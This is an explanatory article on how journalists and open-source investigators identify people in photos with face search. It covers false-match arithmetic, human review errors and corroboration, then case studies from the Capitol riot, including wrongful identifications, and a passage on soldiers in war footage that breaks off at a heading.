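# Identifying people in photos for journalism, fact-checking and open-source investigation

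## Why reporters name people in photos and how a face search works

Journalists, fact-checkers and open-source investigators routinely identify people in photos and video. Open-source investigation is research that relies on publicly available material such as social media posts, video, court records and satellite images. To identify people, reporters traditionally relied on a caption, a name tag or somebody who knew the face. Since the late 2010s they have also had face search engines, which take a photo of a face and return similar faces from a large collection of images. Some are open to anyone for a few dollars a month.

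Reporters name people in photos for three main reasons. One is to hold someone to account. In May 2022, journalists at the Russian outlet IStories used FindClone, which searches for faces on the Russian social network VKontakte, to help identify a soldier involved in the killing of nine unarmed civilians in Bucha, according to AlgorithmWatch's *War Crimes OSINT, Harassment, Doxxing Police and Protesters*. Another reason is to check a claim about a picture, or an impression it gives. At Vladimir Putin's rally in Moscow in March 2022, a man in large headphones near the stage looked like a sound engineer. The Prague-based broadcaster Radio Liberty ran his face through FindClone and concluded that he worked for the Federal Guard Service, which protects the president. The third reason is to find witnesses or victims. Researchers searched for the faces of dead and captured Russian soldiers that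 had appeared on a Telegram channel, found the men's social media pages, and interviewed their relatives.

Not all of these jobs require publishing the name. A reporter who finds a witness may quote her anonymously, and a fact-checker often needs to show only that the man in the picture is not who the post says he is. Identifying someone and publishing the name are separate decisions, and much of the harm comes from treating them as one. In March 2022 the Russian Embassy in London posted a video of a woman who said she was in besieged Mariupol. Half an hour later, AlgorithmWatch reports, the Dutch journalist Henk van Ess tweeted that she was a particular woman in Magadan, in Russia's far east. He later posted that the match was wrong, but the Magadan woman's picture stayed in the thread, along with a link to a summer camp she had once attended. Van Ess defends working in public, saying that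 peers can comment and newcomers can learn. That is a fair argument for showing methods, but a weaker one for showing a stranger's face before the search is finished.

Naming someone correctly can also harm them. In July 2019 a Russian anti-corruption project began posting the names and VKontakte profiles of police officers photographed beating demonstrators in Moscow. Several officers complained of threats, and within days a website appeared that claimed to identify the demonstrators. People on both sides could say they had been doxxed, meaning that someone had published their identity or private details in a way that exposed them to harassment.

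Whether to name someone in a photo depends largely on who they are. A public figure is someone whose office, fame or part in a public controversy reduces the privacy or legal protection they can expect, though courts and press codes define the term differently. A newsworthy private person has no public role, but their conduct or presence at an event has become a matter of public interest. Rioters, conscripts and bystanders are usually in this group.

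### From a face to a ranked list

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes the fixed order in which face recognition software works. Patrick Grother works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US institute whose tests are the industry's benchmark.

1. The software detects a face in the image and aligns it, so that the eyes and mouth sit in roughly standard positions.
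2. A neural network converts the aligned face into a vector, a long list of numbers that engineers also call a template or embedding. Training pushes the network to give similar vectors to two photos of one person and dissimilar vectors to photos of two people. The individual numbers do not stand for nameable traits such as the length of a nose.
3. The software compares the new vector with a stored one and produces a similarity score.
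4. It checks the score against a threshold, which the system's owner has chosen.
5. In a search, it sorts the stored faces by score and returns the highest. Each is a candidate match, a face that software returns as similar before anyone has confirmed who it is.

A common method for the third step is cosine similarity. For vectors *a* and *b*, the score is *a·b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as they become unrelated.

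Other developers use other scales, some running from 0 to 100 and some from 300 to 10,000. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) cautions that a similarity score cannot be read as the probability of a match. Grother demonstrates this with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 program scored the pair at 6803.72 and a 2025 program at 0.4118. Both results were strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would score so high. A 2014 program gave the pair a higher score than the 2025 program did, 0.562, but failed to match them. So when Radio Liberty checked its man in the headphones with Microsoft's Azure software, the "confidence score" of 74% did not mean a 74% chance that he was the guard.

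The same technology is used for two tasks. Verification, or one-to-one comparison, checks whether two photos show the same person. A phone does this when it unlocks by face. Identification, or one-to-many search, compares one face with a collection to find out who it might be. Search is harder because, when the person sought is not in the collection, the software has to give every stored face a low score, and one error produces a false lead.

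A high threshold produces few false matches but misses more true ones, while a low threshold does the reverse. Police investigations often use no threshold, and the system returns a fixed number of candidates, say eight, however low their scores. Grother points out that for people who are not in the database, the algorithm's false alarm rate is then 100%, because it always returns some candidate. Only the human reviewing the list can determine that none of the candidates is the right person.

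### The arithmetic of a large collection

Suppose that a program, comparing two random strangers, wrongly passes them as the same person with probability *f*, the false match rate. If it compares a face with *N* stored faces of other people, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*,

which is close to *N* × *f* as long as that product is small. Grother applies this to a casino with a watch list of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off an alarm. With 10,000 visitors a day, that makes five false alarms daily.

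Now take an illustrative face search engine with 900 million stored faces and the same rate of one false match per million comparisons, which is the default setting in NIST's one-to-one tests, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The chance of at least one false match is now a certainty for all practical purposes. The useful quantity is the expected number of false matches, which is still *N* × *f*:

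900,000,000 × 0.000001 = 900.

About 900 strangers pass the threshold, or slightly fewer if some appear in the collection more than once. An error rate that sounds almost perfect on a phone therefore produces hundreds of false matches in this search. Real collections can be larger. Bellingcat's *PimEyes*, an entry in the open-source investigation group's toolkit for researchers, cites the chief executive of the search engine PimEyes, who put its index at no more than about 2.1 billion faces in 2022.

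The false match rate varies between groups of people, although the sum treats it as one number. Grother shows that a 2023 algorithm, at the same threshold, had a rate of about 1 in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. NIST's tests have generally found more false matches among women, among East Asian and African faces, and among the old and the very young, although the size of the gap varies greatly between products. Reporters seldom know which algorithm a commercial search engine uses, so they do not know which of these rates applies.

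Ranking the results helps a good deal, because if the right person is in the collection and the photo is decent, he will normally outscore all 900 strangers and appear first. If he is absent, the highest-scoring stranger appears first, and the page of results looks much the same. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes this as a central problem of one-to-many search and proposes checking where the top candidate's other stored photos rank. If he is the person sought, those photos should rank high too, whereas a lookalike may have come first only because of the angle of one photo. The paper trains a classifier on those rankings to predict whether the person sought is in the collection, and reports that it is about equally accurate across demographic groups. Investigators can make a similar check by eye, by seeing whether the search returns several different photos of the candidate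 or only one.

### Why a second program adds little

A researcher who finds a promising face may put the two photos into another company's face recognition program and take a high score as confirmation. Van Ess did this with the woman in the embassy video and got her name wrong, relying on a PimEyes result and a confidence score from Azure.

The second program's error rate applies to pairs of strangers chosen at random, but the first program selected this pair by searching the whole collection for the face most like the one in the photo. If the two programs made unrelated mistakes, the second would pass only one in a million of the 900 strangers that the first had passed, an expected 0.0009 people, and its agreement would be close to proof. But both programs measure facial likeness, so two people who get a high score from one will often get a high score from the other. If the second program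 passed even a third of the 900, 300 would remain. (The third is an assumption; the true share depends on the programs and the photos.) A low score from the second program is more informative than a high one, since it gives some reason to drop the candidate. A high score is weak evidence and does not count as corroboration, which means evidence for an identity that does not depend on facial likeness, such as a court record, a phone number or the person's own admission.

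An experiment on police lineups shows how strongly a face search's selection of lookalikes can affect a second judgment, even when a person makes it. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) had 104 participants at the University of Notre Dame learn a man's face from several photographs, wait a minute, and then look through six photos one at a time. In most lineups, the researchers replaced the man with the closest lookalike that a face program had found among 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 booking photos. The other five "filler" faces were the same each time.

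| Photos searched | Similarity of lookalike to the real man (mean) | Participants picked the lookalike | Participants correctly said he was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.181 | 8.2% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.249 | 8.7% | 57.2% |
| about 24,000 | 0.406 | 20.2% | 37.5% |

At the largest size, participants chose the lookalike about two and a half times as often as the average filler. However, the study used only eight target faces, all of Black men, and increasing the search from 500 to 5,000 photos made no measurable difference to the choices. The evidence that larger searches also make people more confident in their mistakes is thin, because only one of the three comparisons between lineups without the target showed a significant difference. But real searches can cover far more than 24,000 photos. Argueta and colleagues note that police searched 49 million in a case that led to a wrongful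 arrest in Michigan, and they suspect that at that scale the closest-matching stranger may be practically a double.

### What NIST's tests measure

The best algorithms are very accurate and still improving. An algorithm that placed only 11th in NIST's March 2025 update ranked the right person first in 99.93% of searches of webcam images against 1.6 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. The latest results date from August 2026, when the French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top performance in the one-to-many test.

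Grother placed his own 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms, using snapshots from other years. The algorithms ranked his portrait first, with a high score, when he searched with a photo in shadow, one with his head tilted by 55 degrees, and one in full profile. Most of the algorithms failed on a few other snapshots. He concludes that a search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photo is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited.

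A journalist can rarely be sure that all of those conditions hold, least of all the second. The 99.93% covers only "mated" searches, those for people NIST knew were in the gallery. It doesn't measure how often a search for an absent person returns a stranger who looks like a plausible match. Measuring that requires a test with a threshold. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that in July 2024 an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a setting where one in a thousand searches for an absent person returned anyone. In a gallery of 1.6 million, that setting implies less than one false match per billion comparisons. At that rate, with a top algorithm and good photos both in the search and in the gallery, searching the 900 million faces in the example above would return an average of less than one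 stranger instead of 900.

Face search works best when both photos are good, but news pictures usually aren't. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributed its low error rates to good-quality mugshots of cooperative subjects, and reported that accuracy fell on webcam pictures and on "wild" images taken without any control. Algorithms have improved since then, but poor images still cause errors. A blurred face can match the wrong person as well as go unmatched. Grother shows that a face only 32 by 24 pixels in size received a high score against a photo of somebody else. Turning the head away from the camera also increases both missed matches and false ones. A still from the back of a crowd, enlarged until the face fills the frame, is therefore risky to search with.

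Age also matters, particularly when the only photo online is a school picture. One 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys when the stored photo was from their early teens and the search photo was taken ten years later.

### What happens when people choose from the list

Face search engines return a list of candidates and leave the user to decide whether any of them is the right person. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, measured how well people do this, using real passport photos and the commercial software that Australian passport staff used at work. For each applicant, the software searched more than a million passport photos and returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an earlier photo of the applicant. Participants had to pick the match or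 say that there was none.

In the first experiment, 36 students judged 300 lists each. They were right on 45.1% of the lists for adults, whose earlier photos were on average almost ten years old, and on 39.0% of the lists for children. Half of the lists contained no match, so answering "not there" every time would have scored 50%.

The second experiment included professionals and allowed 18 seconds per list. The 48 untrained participants scored 47.6%. The 24 passport officers who checked such lists as part of their job did about the same, at 48.1%, and their years of service made no difference. Seven specialist examiners, who had more training and experience of detailed comparison work, scored 69.1%. They missed true matches as often as everyone else but named the wrong person less often, which is the skill a newsroom needs most.

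White and colleagues suggest that halving the software's benchmark score could give an estimate of a whole system's accuracy. That seems too simple, because the software is more than a decade old, real matches are far rarer at a passport office than in the test, and a reporter can spend longer than 18 seconds on a face. But the main result fits with others. People made errors about 30% of the time in an older test with ten photos taken only minutes apart. White and colleagues attribute part of the extra difficulty in their own test to the software, which searches a huge database and finds strangers who look more like the person than those a researcher could pick by hand from a small one. People also make mistakes in person: passport officers who compared photos with live people accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photos (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*).

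Better software may make the examiner's job harder. Argueta and colleagues review a study in which newer algorithms produced lists of strangers who looked more like the target, so examiners did worse whether or not the target was on the list. In another study, longer candidate lists led to more false identifications and fewer correct ones.

The software's result also influences the person who reviews it. In the experiments in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, participants judged whether pairs of faces showed the same person, and each pair carried a label such as "match". When the label didn't include a result, they were right on 74% to 88% of the matching pairs but only 40% to 69% of the mismatched ones. Wrong labels generally made them less accurate. It would therefore make sense for a second reporter to compare the two photos before learning the score or the name.

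### The checks before a name

Bellingcat tells its researchers always to combine a face search with other methods, because a search alone is never enough to establish that two pictures show the same person. Often they can identify someone without using the face at all, from a caption, name tag, uniform, place or other clue. This is called contextual identification, and it avoids the lookalike problem because it doesn't depend on a search that selects faces for their resemblance.

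After a face search produces a candidate, the first check is to compare details closely. Aric Toler, then Bellingcat's director of training and research, told AlgorithmWatch that he looks for unusual features "such as moles, ear lobe shape, freckles, scars". These are most useful for ruling somebody out. Grother counts this among the few tasks at which people may still beat the algorithms. If the images are sharp enough, a person can notice a small mark that appears in only one photo and say with some confidence that the two faces differ. A shared mole or scar supports a match, especially if it is rare, but an ordinary ear lobe adds very little support. Hair is a poor guide. Argueta and colleagues noticed that their participants relied on it heavily, and sometimes rejected genuine photos of a man because he had changed his haircut.

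The next kind of evidence is records that don't depend on the face. Toler mentions contextual information and matching a phone number from a VKontakte profile. Other examples are a court filing, a staff list, or a post by the person that puts them in the right town on the right day. The record has to connect the candidate to the event. A phone number may prove that a profile belongs to a certain man in Omsk without proving that he is the man in the video. The record also has to be independent, because a second website that copied its caption from the first adds no evidence. Such records can distinguish identical twins, who make up about 0.7% of the US population and whom face software tends to confuse. Some lawmakers now require police to have evidence beyond a face match too. Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, officers who have used face recognition to identify a suspect may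 not hold a lineup without other evidence against that person.

The last check is to ask the person whether the identification is right and give them time to answer. An admission is strong corroboration, but a denial is less conclusive. When an IStories reporter telephoned the wife of the soldier in the Bucha case, she called the photo a fake because her husband was clean-shaven in it. A reporter can test that objection against dated pictures. Sometimes the person's answer settles the question immediately. Argueta and colleagues describe a woman whom US police arrested after a face search and a photo lineup. She had been eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, and the victim's description of the culprit mentioned no pregnancy.

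## The Capitol riot: volunteers, reporters and wrong names

On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump broke into the US Capitol to stop Congress from certifying Joe Biden's election victory. They assaulted more than 140 police officers, according to the Justice Department's *48 Months Since the Jan. 6 Attack on U.S. Capitol* (2025). Police arrested few of them that day, so the authorities had to identify most of them later from pictures.

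Rioters livestreamed the attack and posted selfies from inside the Capitol, and press photographers and security cameras recorded much of the rest. By mid-January prosecutors had charged almost 100 people. Most of them had turned themselves in, posted about the riot online, or been reported by acquaintances, according to a Reuters story carried by the Philippine news site Rappler.

The Prosecution Project, a research group that tracks US felony cases of political violence, later studied a random sample of 521 defendants. One of its researchers reports the results in Democracy Docket's *Pardon Me, but Who Was Just Pardoned?* Social media helped identify 63% of the defendants, most often through their own posts or livestreams. Members of the public helped identify 59%. The FBI's published appeals with photos of unknown rioters helped identify only 18%. Many tips came from friends and relatives.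 Strangers with research skills were most useful when nobody close to a rioter came forward, or when the rioter had covered his face.

### Larry Brock in the Senate chamber

One news photograph showed a man on the Senate floor in a combat helmet and body armour, holding a bunch of plastic zip-tie handcuffs. Twitter users were soon calling him "Zip-Tie Guy", according to Snopes' *1 Year Later* (2022). John Scott-Railton, a senior researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, took notice of the handcuffs because they could be used to detain people or take hostages. He asked for help online, and hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, joined in, according to the Pennsylvania public broadcaster WITF.

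Michael Sheldon, a research associate at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found the name with a face search. He had bought a program that looks for similar faces on sites such as mugshot collections and university alumni lists. He told Reuters that it linked the man to a headshot on Alumnius.net under the name Larry Brock. Sheldon double-checked likely matches with Microsoft's Azure software, but this adds little because both programs measure how similar two faces look.

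The man's equipment was better evidence. He wore a Texas flag and a patch of the 706th Fighter Squadron. Air Force Times' *Insurrectionist zip tie guy identified as retired Air Force lieutenant colonel* (2021) quotes Scott-Railton telling the New Yorker that he had combined face recognition and image enhancement with "contextual clues from his military paraphernalia". Brock was a retired Air Force officer from Texas. Keller (2021), in *Air Force veteran identified as zip-tie-touting Capitol intruder*, reports that Brock had listed service as a flight commander in the same squadron on a LinkedIn profile that has since disappeared.

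A rough sum shows how much the patch helps. Suppose a face search passes 900 strangers, as in the earlier example of a collection of 900 million faces. Suppose also that 1,000 living men once served in the squadron, out of roughly 130 million American men. If the strangers were a random draw from those men, the expected number who had also served in it would be

900 × 1,000 / 130,000,000 ≈ 0.007.

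The 1,000 is a guess, and retired officers probably look more alike than men in general do, so the true figure is higher. But even ten times as many would be less than a tenth of one person. The weak point is the link between the patch and its wearer, since anyone can buy a squadron patch.

Ronan Farrow of the New Yorker asked Brock, who confirmed that he was the man in the photos and videos. The magazine published the interview on Friday 8 January, two days after the riot. That Sunday evening, federal prosecutors in Washington announced his arrest in Texas on charges including violent entry.

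Brock admitted who he was but said he had found the handcuffs on the floor and had meant to give them to an officer. He denied going into the offices of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, although he appears to come out of them in a video by the British broadcaster ITV. Farrow reported both the denial and the video. Even with the right name, a reporter needs separate evidence for each thing the person is alleged to have done.

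The second man with handcuffs was harder to identify because he wore black camouflage from head to toe and a scarf over his face. Scott-Railton and his helpers found a photo of him from earlier in the day, beside a woman in a plaid shirt and a military vest. Using the pair's clothing and the fact that they were together, they found a still earlier video from a Washington hotel that showed the man's face uncovered. Once they could see his face, they traced him to his social media posts and named him as Eric Munchel of Tennessee. Prosecutors announced his arrest on the same evening as Brock's.

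### The Sedition Hunters

Other volunteers kept up this kind of work for years. Hundreds of people, many with no training in intelligence or police work, went through the footage in loose online groups. The best known was Sedition Hunters, and another was Deep State Dogs. Michigan Public's *The FBI Keeps Using Clues From Volunteer Sleuths*, an NPR report from August 2021, describes their methods. A stay-at-home mother in Washington state kept a spreadsheet of details from each video, such as a pink hat, so that others could find the same person from another angle. A Danish volunteer, Tommy Carstensen, used the music in the background to work out when clips were filmed, and placed those with Elton John playing at about 2 p.m.

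Deep State Dogs' most important identification was of the man who used a Taser on Michael Fanone, a Washington police officer. Forrest Rogers, a member of the group, went through the video frame by frame, following the hand that held the Taser. The group found the same man elsewhere in the crowd, including in a frontal view, and sent the FBI a compilation. Law enforcement later named him as Daniel Rodriguez, and prosecutors cited two of the group's videos in the case.

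Some volunteers also used face recognition software. According to Business Insider, they matched one man, whom they called "RayBanTerrorist" after his sunglasses, to an Instagram post. The FBI used similar tools. In one assault case, it matched a photo from the riot to the Instagram account of the suspect's acquaintance, so people can be found through pictures that somebody else posted. Mortensen (2025), in *Sneaking AI through the back door*, found that social media supplied almost a third of the images the FBI used to identify rioters. She calls the Sedition Hunters' use of face recognition "key, yet obscure". That obscurity makes their error rate impossible to calculate, because outsiders see the successes that reach court and some of the failures that reach Twitter, but not the candidates volunteers considered and dropped.

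By August 2021 prosecutors had filed more than 575 criminal complaints. At least 13 of them, about 2%, named the Sedition Hunters, and at least a dozen cited face recognition. The 2% understates the volunteers' role, because other complaints cited individual volunteers' social media handles or evidence from tipsters who did not seem to know the accused. But the California television station KION pointed out that year that it was often unclear whether the volunteers had helped or the FBI had already identified the suspect.

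About a year after the riot, HuffPost's *The FBI's Secret Weapon In The Capitol Attack Manhunt* reported that volunteers had archived more than 2,000 Facebook accounts and identified hundreds of people whom prosecutors had not yet charged. By then the FBI had received over 250,000 tips from the public, according to The Daily Beast's *Inside the Feds’ Hunt for Hundreds of Capitol Riot Fugitives*. In January 2025, at the end of the investigation, the Justice Department said about 1,583 people had been charged in federal court.

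### Three early mistakes

In the worst of the early errors, people on Twitter misidentified a man filmed throwing a fire extinguisher at police officers on the west side of the Capitol. He wore a hat marked "CFD", and they took him for a retired Chicago firefighter who looked similar. That week the FBI arrested a different man, also a retired firefighter, from Chester, Pennsylvania.

Contextual identification went wrong here because "CFD" can stand for the fire department of any city whose name begins with C. Once the searchers had settled on Chicago, they looked for and found a resemblance among the department's many retired men.

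The accused man had been about 700 miles from Washington and had shop receipts to prove it. He wasn't on social media, and learned of the accusation from screenshots that friends sent him. CBS Chicago's *Former Chicago Firefighter Fights To Clear Name After Being Falsely Blamed* reported that callers left messages describing him as a murderer and a traitor. Strangers drove past his home, and police stationed a car outside to protect his family. He said he no longer felt the same about leaving the house. In NBC Chicago's *‘Needs to Stop:' Internet Users Misidentify Retired Chicago Firefighter as Riot Suspect*, he called for the people who had named him to face consequences.

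At least one reporter received the same name and held it back. STATter911's *Twitter sleuths wrongly accuse retired firefighter in Capitol riot attack on police* (2021) describes how the editor of that fire service news site looked into tips from across the country. He saw that it would be a big story if the name was right, partly because the man's son was a police officer. The son's job made the story more attractive but no more likely to be true. The number of tips didn't help confirm the name either, because people who have all read the same tweet count as one source.

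Posts also misidentified a man in a yellow sweatshirt who was photographed inside the Capitol with a tattoo on his hand. They described the tattoo as a hammer and sickle, and offered a picture from a Philadelphia antifascist website as proof that he belonged to "antifa", the loose far-left movement. The picture showed a different man, a mixed martial arts fighter from Baltimore. The website had published it in a collection about people it linked to a white nationalist group, not to antifa.

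Lead Stories' *Tattooed Man Wearing Horns Storming The Capitol Is NOT Antifa/Pedophile* (2021) first compared the two faces and concluded from the arch of the eyebrows and the growth of facial hair that they did not appear to belong to the same man. That was a cautious conclusion from fairly weak evidence, since people shave and pluck their eyebrows, and the fact-checkers had no recent photo of the fighter's hands. Lead Stories' *Man Pictured Inside Capitol Does NOT Have A Hammer And Sickle Tattoo* (2021) then provided much stronger evidence by identifying the man in the sweatshirt as a video game streamer, whose own photos showed that the tattoo was a symbol from the game *Dishonored*. Finding out who is in a photo can clear a lookalike more firmly than comparing facial features. The known harm to the fighter is that strangers circulated his picture and claimed it showed a man who had broken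 into the Capitol.

The third error appeared in the Washington Times, which reported late on the day of the riot that face recognition software from the company XRVision had identified two antifa members in the crowd. In a correction above the story, The Washington Times (2021) says that XRVision "did not identify any Antifa members" and apologises to the company. According to the corrected article, the software had instead found neo-Nazis and other extremists.

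The newspaper should have questioned the original claim before publishing it. Face recognition compares faces and cannot detect political beliefs, so a label such as "antifa member" has to come from whoever captioned the stored photo. A reporter would need to see that photo and ask who wrote the caption and on what evidence. The newspaper apologised to XRVision but not to the two people it had assigned to the wrong movement. The error probably harmed them less than it harmed the company, because the corrected article names neither of them. It harmed the public more than either, by making a rumour look technically supported. Snopes' *Were Antifa Members Identified at Capitol Riot with Facial Recognition Software?* debunked that rumour, along with the story about the tattoo.

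### A match by gait

In November 2025, almost five years after the riot, the conservative outlet Blaze Media made a graver accusation, linking a former Capitol Police officer to the pipe bombs left outside the Republican and Democratic party headquarters before the riot. The FBI had surveillance video but could not name a suspect. The story relied on gait analysis, in which software compares how two people walk. According to the media newsletter Status, the Blaze named the woman, published several photographs of her and presented the match as a near certainty.

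Raw Story's *Right-wing outlet just exposed itself to 'mammoth libel lawsuit'* notes that The Blaze released no side-by-side video and little detail of the analysis. That meant nobody else could test it. Several Republican members of Congress spread the story anyway.

A gait, like a face, can match many people in a large population. If one adult in 10,000 walked enough like the bomber for the software to report a match, an urban area with five million adults would have 500 such people. The American Bar Association has cautioned against using gait alone to identify a suspect, according to Straight Arrow News' *Conservative publication identified a suspect in Jan. 6 pipe bomb case*.

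Other evidence seemed to support the gait match. Investigators had connected a transit card to a person of interest in the case, and the card's owner lived next door to the officer. But the owner told The Daily Wire (*There's A New Development To The Blaze's Jan 6 Pipe Bomb Story*) that a friend, not the officer, had used the card. Speaking to him before publication might have removed the match's main support.

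On 4 December 2025 the FBI announced that its suspect was a man, who allegedly confessed. The Blaze then fired the reporter and retracted the story, according to Law&Crime. By then the FBI had investigated Shauni Kerkhoff, the former officer whom the Blaze had accused, and her employer, the CIA, had also acted on the accusation. She alleges that agents in tactical gear came to her home with bomb-sniffing dogs and a helicopter, as The Bulwark's *Lawsuit* reports. She sued Blaze Media in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ex-Capitol Police officer sues Blaze* (2026).

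The Blaze already knew the harm such an accusation can do. In January 2021 it had run a sympathetic article about the Chicago firefighter, *Twitter mob falsely accused retired Chicago firefighter of murder at the Capitol*, which told readers, "They got the wrong guy."

### Publishing a name or sending it to the FBI

Somebody who thinks they have recognised a rioter can send the name to the FBI without publishing it. Volunteers often collected pictures in public under a nickname or hashtag, such as "#lordlonghair", and gave the real names to the FBI. Scott-Railton shared his work, including names, with law enforcement and also named Brock and Munchel on Twitter.

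When a tip is private, a mistake may go no further than the investigators, who can check it in ways that reporters can't. emptywheel's *False Identifications and Two Delayed Arrests* (2021), a blog post based on court papers, describes one such case. Several people told the FBI that a man in one of its posters was an employee of a submarine builder. They were wrong, and the FBI later arrested the men who were actually in the picture. But Google location data placed the employee inside the Capitol too, and agents used it to work out which videos to check. They found him there in the same clothes he had worn in a photo from the day before. His account also held videos from the riot and a booking at a Washington motel. A newspaper that had printed the tip would have misidentified the man in the poster, and might well have had to retract the claim, even though the employee had also been in the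 Capitol.

Private tips can still do serious harm. In April 2021, about a dozen armed agents searched a home in Homer, Alaska, for a laptop stolen from Pelosi's office. They handcuffed the woman who lived there and took her computers and phones. According to the Peninsula Clarion's *Affidavit for FBI search of Homer residence unsealed*, the FBI's affidavit cited three people who had linked her to photos of the suspect. One had first reported her and her husband after a dispute over masks on a flight, and another knew her personally. Agents also compared the photos with her driving licence and found a picture of her approaching the Capitol in a black coat similar to the suspect's.

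Nearly all of this was evidence of likeness, repeated by different people. The picture in the coat was independent evidence, but it proved only that she had been near the building, which she admitted, saying she had come no closer than 100 yards. The Los Angeles Times' *The FBI raided her home to find Nancy Pelosi's laptop* (2021) reported that in another photo from that day she wore a green blouse and scarf, while the suspect wore a black sweater with large snowflakes. She also pointed out that her ear lobes differed from the suspect's, though the two newspapers disagree about which woman's lobes were attached. Prosecutors later charged a different woman over the laptop.

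The argument for publishing a name is strongest when the public has a reason to know it apart from any prosecution. When a retired lieutenant colonel is on the Senate floor with handcuffs, readers could fairly want answers within days about the military and about how organised the attack was. Publication can also expose a slow investigation. Ryan Reilly of HuffPost told NPR that, a year after the riot, the FBI was still working through hundreds of names from the Sedition Hunters (WGLT, 2022). Volunteers disagreed about whether to carry on.

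Reporters also have reason to be careful about giving private tips to the authorities, because sources may stop talking to a newsroom they regard as an arm of the police. To avoid this, reporters can withhold the name when they ask whether the police are investigating an incident.

None of this justifies publishing a name based on a face match alone. Brock's own answer and a record that did not depend on his face also supported his identification, and his conduct was serious enough to make his identity news. The case against the firefighter involved serious conduct but had neither form of support, and the conduct was someone else's. When a face match is the only evidence against a stranger, a private tip is better than publication, provided it states how weak the evidence is. An investigator who reads "looks similar, wearing a similar coat" has less reason to send a dozen armed agents than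 one who reads "this is her".

### Attackers and people in the crowd

The word "rioter" covers very different conduct. The Justice Department's *Status of Prosecutions Related to the Siege of the Capitol* reports that about 608 of the 1,583 people charged, or 38%, faced charges of assaulting, resisting or impeding officers, or of obstructing them during a civil disorder. Of those, 174 faced a more serious assault charge, for using a dangerous weapon or injuring an officer, as the legal publication Lawfare explains. In the Prosecution Project's sample, 13% faced charges of assaulting an officer or having a weapon, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the Justice Department's includes people who obstructed officers without assaulting them.

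By either count, most defendants were not charged with attacking anyone. Many had walked through the building, a much less serious crime, and others never went in. By early 2022, The Daily Beast reported, the volunteers' lists held some 2,500 names, including people seen on camera only outside. That was more than the roughly 2,000 people the FBI thought had taken part in the attack. If such a list had leaked, people who had only stood outside would have been named alongside the man who used a Taser on Fanone.

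A reporter can avoid that by stating what the footage shows the person doing, and by leaving out the name if it shows them only standing in a crowd, because a photo of a private person at a political rally mostly reveals their politics. Members of Congress and serving police officers are exceptions because they hold public positions, and voters or employers may have good reason to ask why they were there.

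### What the pardons changed

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump pardoned about 1,500 people over the riot and commuted the sentences of 14 more, including leaders of the far-right Oath Keepers and Proud Boys (Rahman, *Full list of January 6 prisoners released by Trump*, 2025). The clemency covered every defendant, violent or not (Michigan Public, *Trump gave pardons to hundreds of violent Jan. 6 rioters*, 2025), including Brock and Munchel. It also freed Rodriguez, who had pleaded guilty to attacking Fanone and was serving 12 years (WHYY, *FBI agents, prosecutors fear retribution from Jan. 6 rioters pardoned by Trump*).

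A pardon removes the punishment but doesn't make the identification false. When Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly dismissed one of the remaining cases, she wrote that pardons "will not change the truth of what happened", the ABA Journal reported. News stories about these people remain accurate, although a story that mentions a conviction should now mention the pardon too. Identifications have become harder to check, however, because the Justice Department and USA Today took down their pages tracking the defendants. The FBI's pages on the investigation also disappeared, including photos of suspects it was still looking for, according to NBC Washington. Someone who finds an old tweet naming someone as a rioter can no longer use those pages to see whether prosecutors charged that person.

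*DOJ considers charging 200 more people* (Norman-Diamond, 2025) reported that two weeks before the pardons, the Justice Department was considering charges against up to 200 more people, 60 of them suspected of assaulting or impeding police. With the investigation over, no court is likely to test volunteers' identifications of people who had not been charged, so accurate names will not lead to prosecution and people wrongly named will have no verdict to clear them. The case for private tips had assumed an agency willing to act on them, which no longer existed for this riot.

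The pardons also made it more dangerous to have helped the FBI. Most Sedition Hunters had stayed anonymous from the start, and the extremism researcher Heidi Beirich had told Scripps News that anyone found helping the FBI would become a target. Evidence of what happened after the pardons comes mainly from people whose names were already known. Jackson Reffitt, who had reported his father to the FBI, spoke to Democracy Now! from an undisclosed location after receiving numerous death threats. Officials who had worked on the cases told reporters that they were also being threatened, and that many of them no longer bothered to report the threats.

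Lawfare's June 2026 study, *The Jan. 6 Pardons* (Pompilio, 2026), examined how many clemency recipients had faced other charges. The study counted at least 97 people accused of new crimes, about 6% of everyone charged over the riot, according to Political Wire's *At Least 97 Capitol Rioters Accused of New Crimes* (2026). A new charge can be a good reason to report an old identification again. If a man walked through the Capitol in 2021 and has done nothing newsworthy since, that reason is missing, and putting his name back under the photograph becomes harder to justify each year.

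## Soldiers in war footage

A soldier acts for a state, so the public has a stronger claim to know what he does than what a bystander does. But he holds no elected office, few people have heard of him, and he may have had no choice about serving. Soldiers therefore don't fit neatly into the usual categories of public figure and private person. A commander who appears in his force's propaganda is close to a public figure, while a conscript standing in a row of sailors is close to a private person. Prisoners often can't avoid being filmed, and soldiers who have died can't correct a mistaken identification. A photograph of a man in uniform shows at most that he served, not that he committed a crime.

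### The crew of the Moskva

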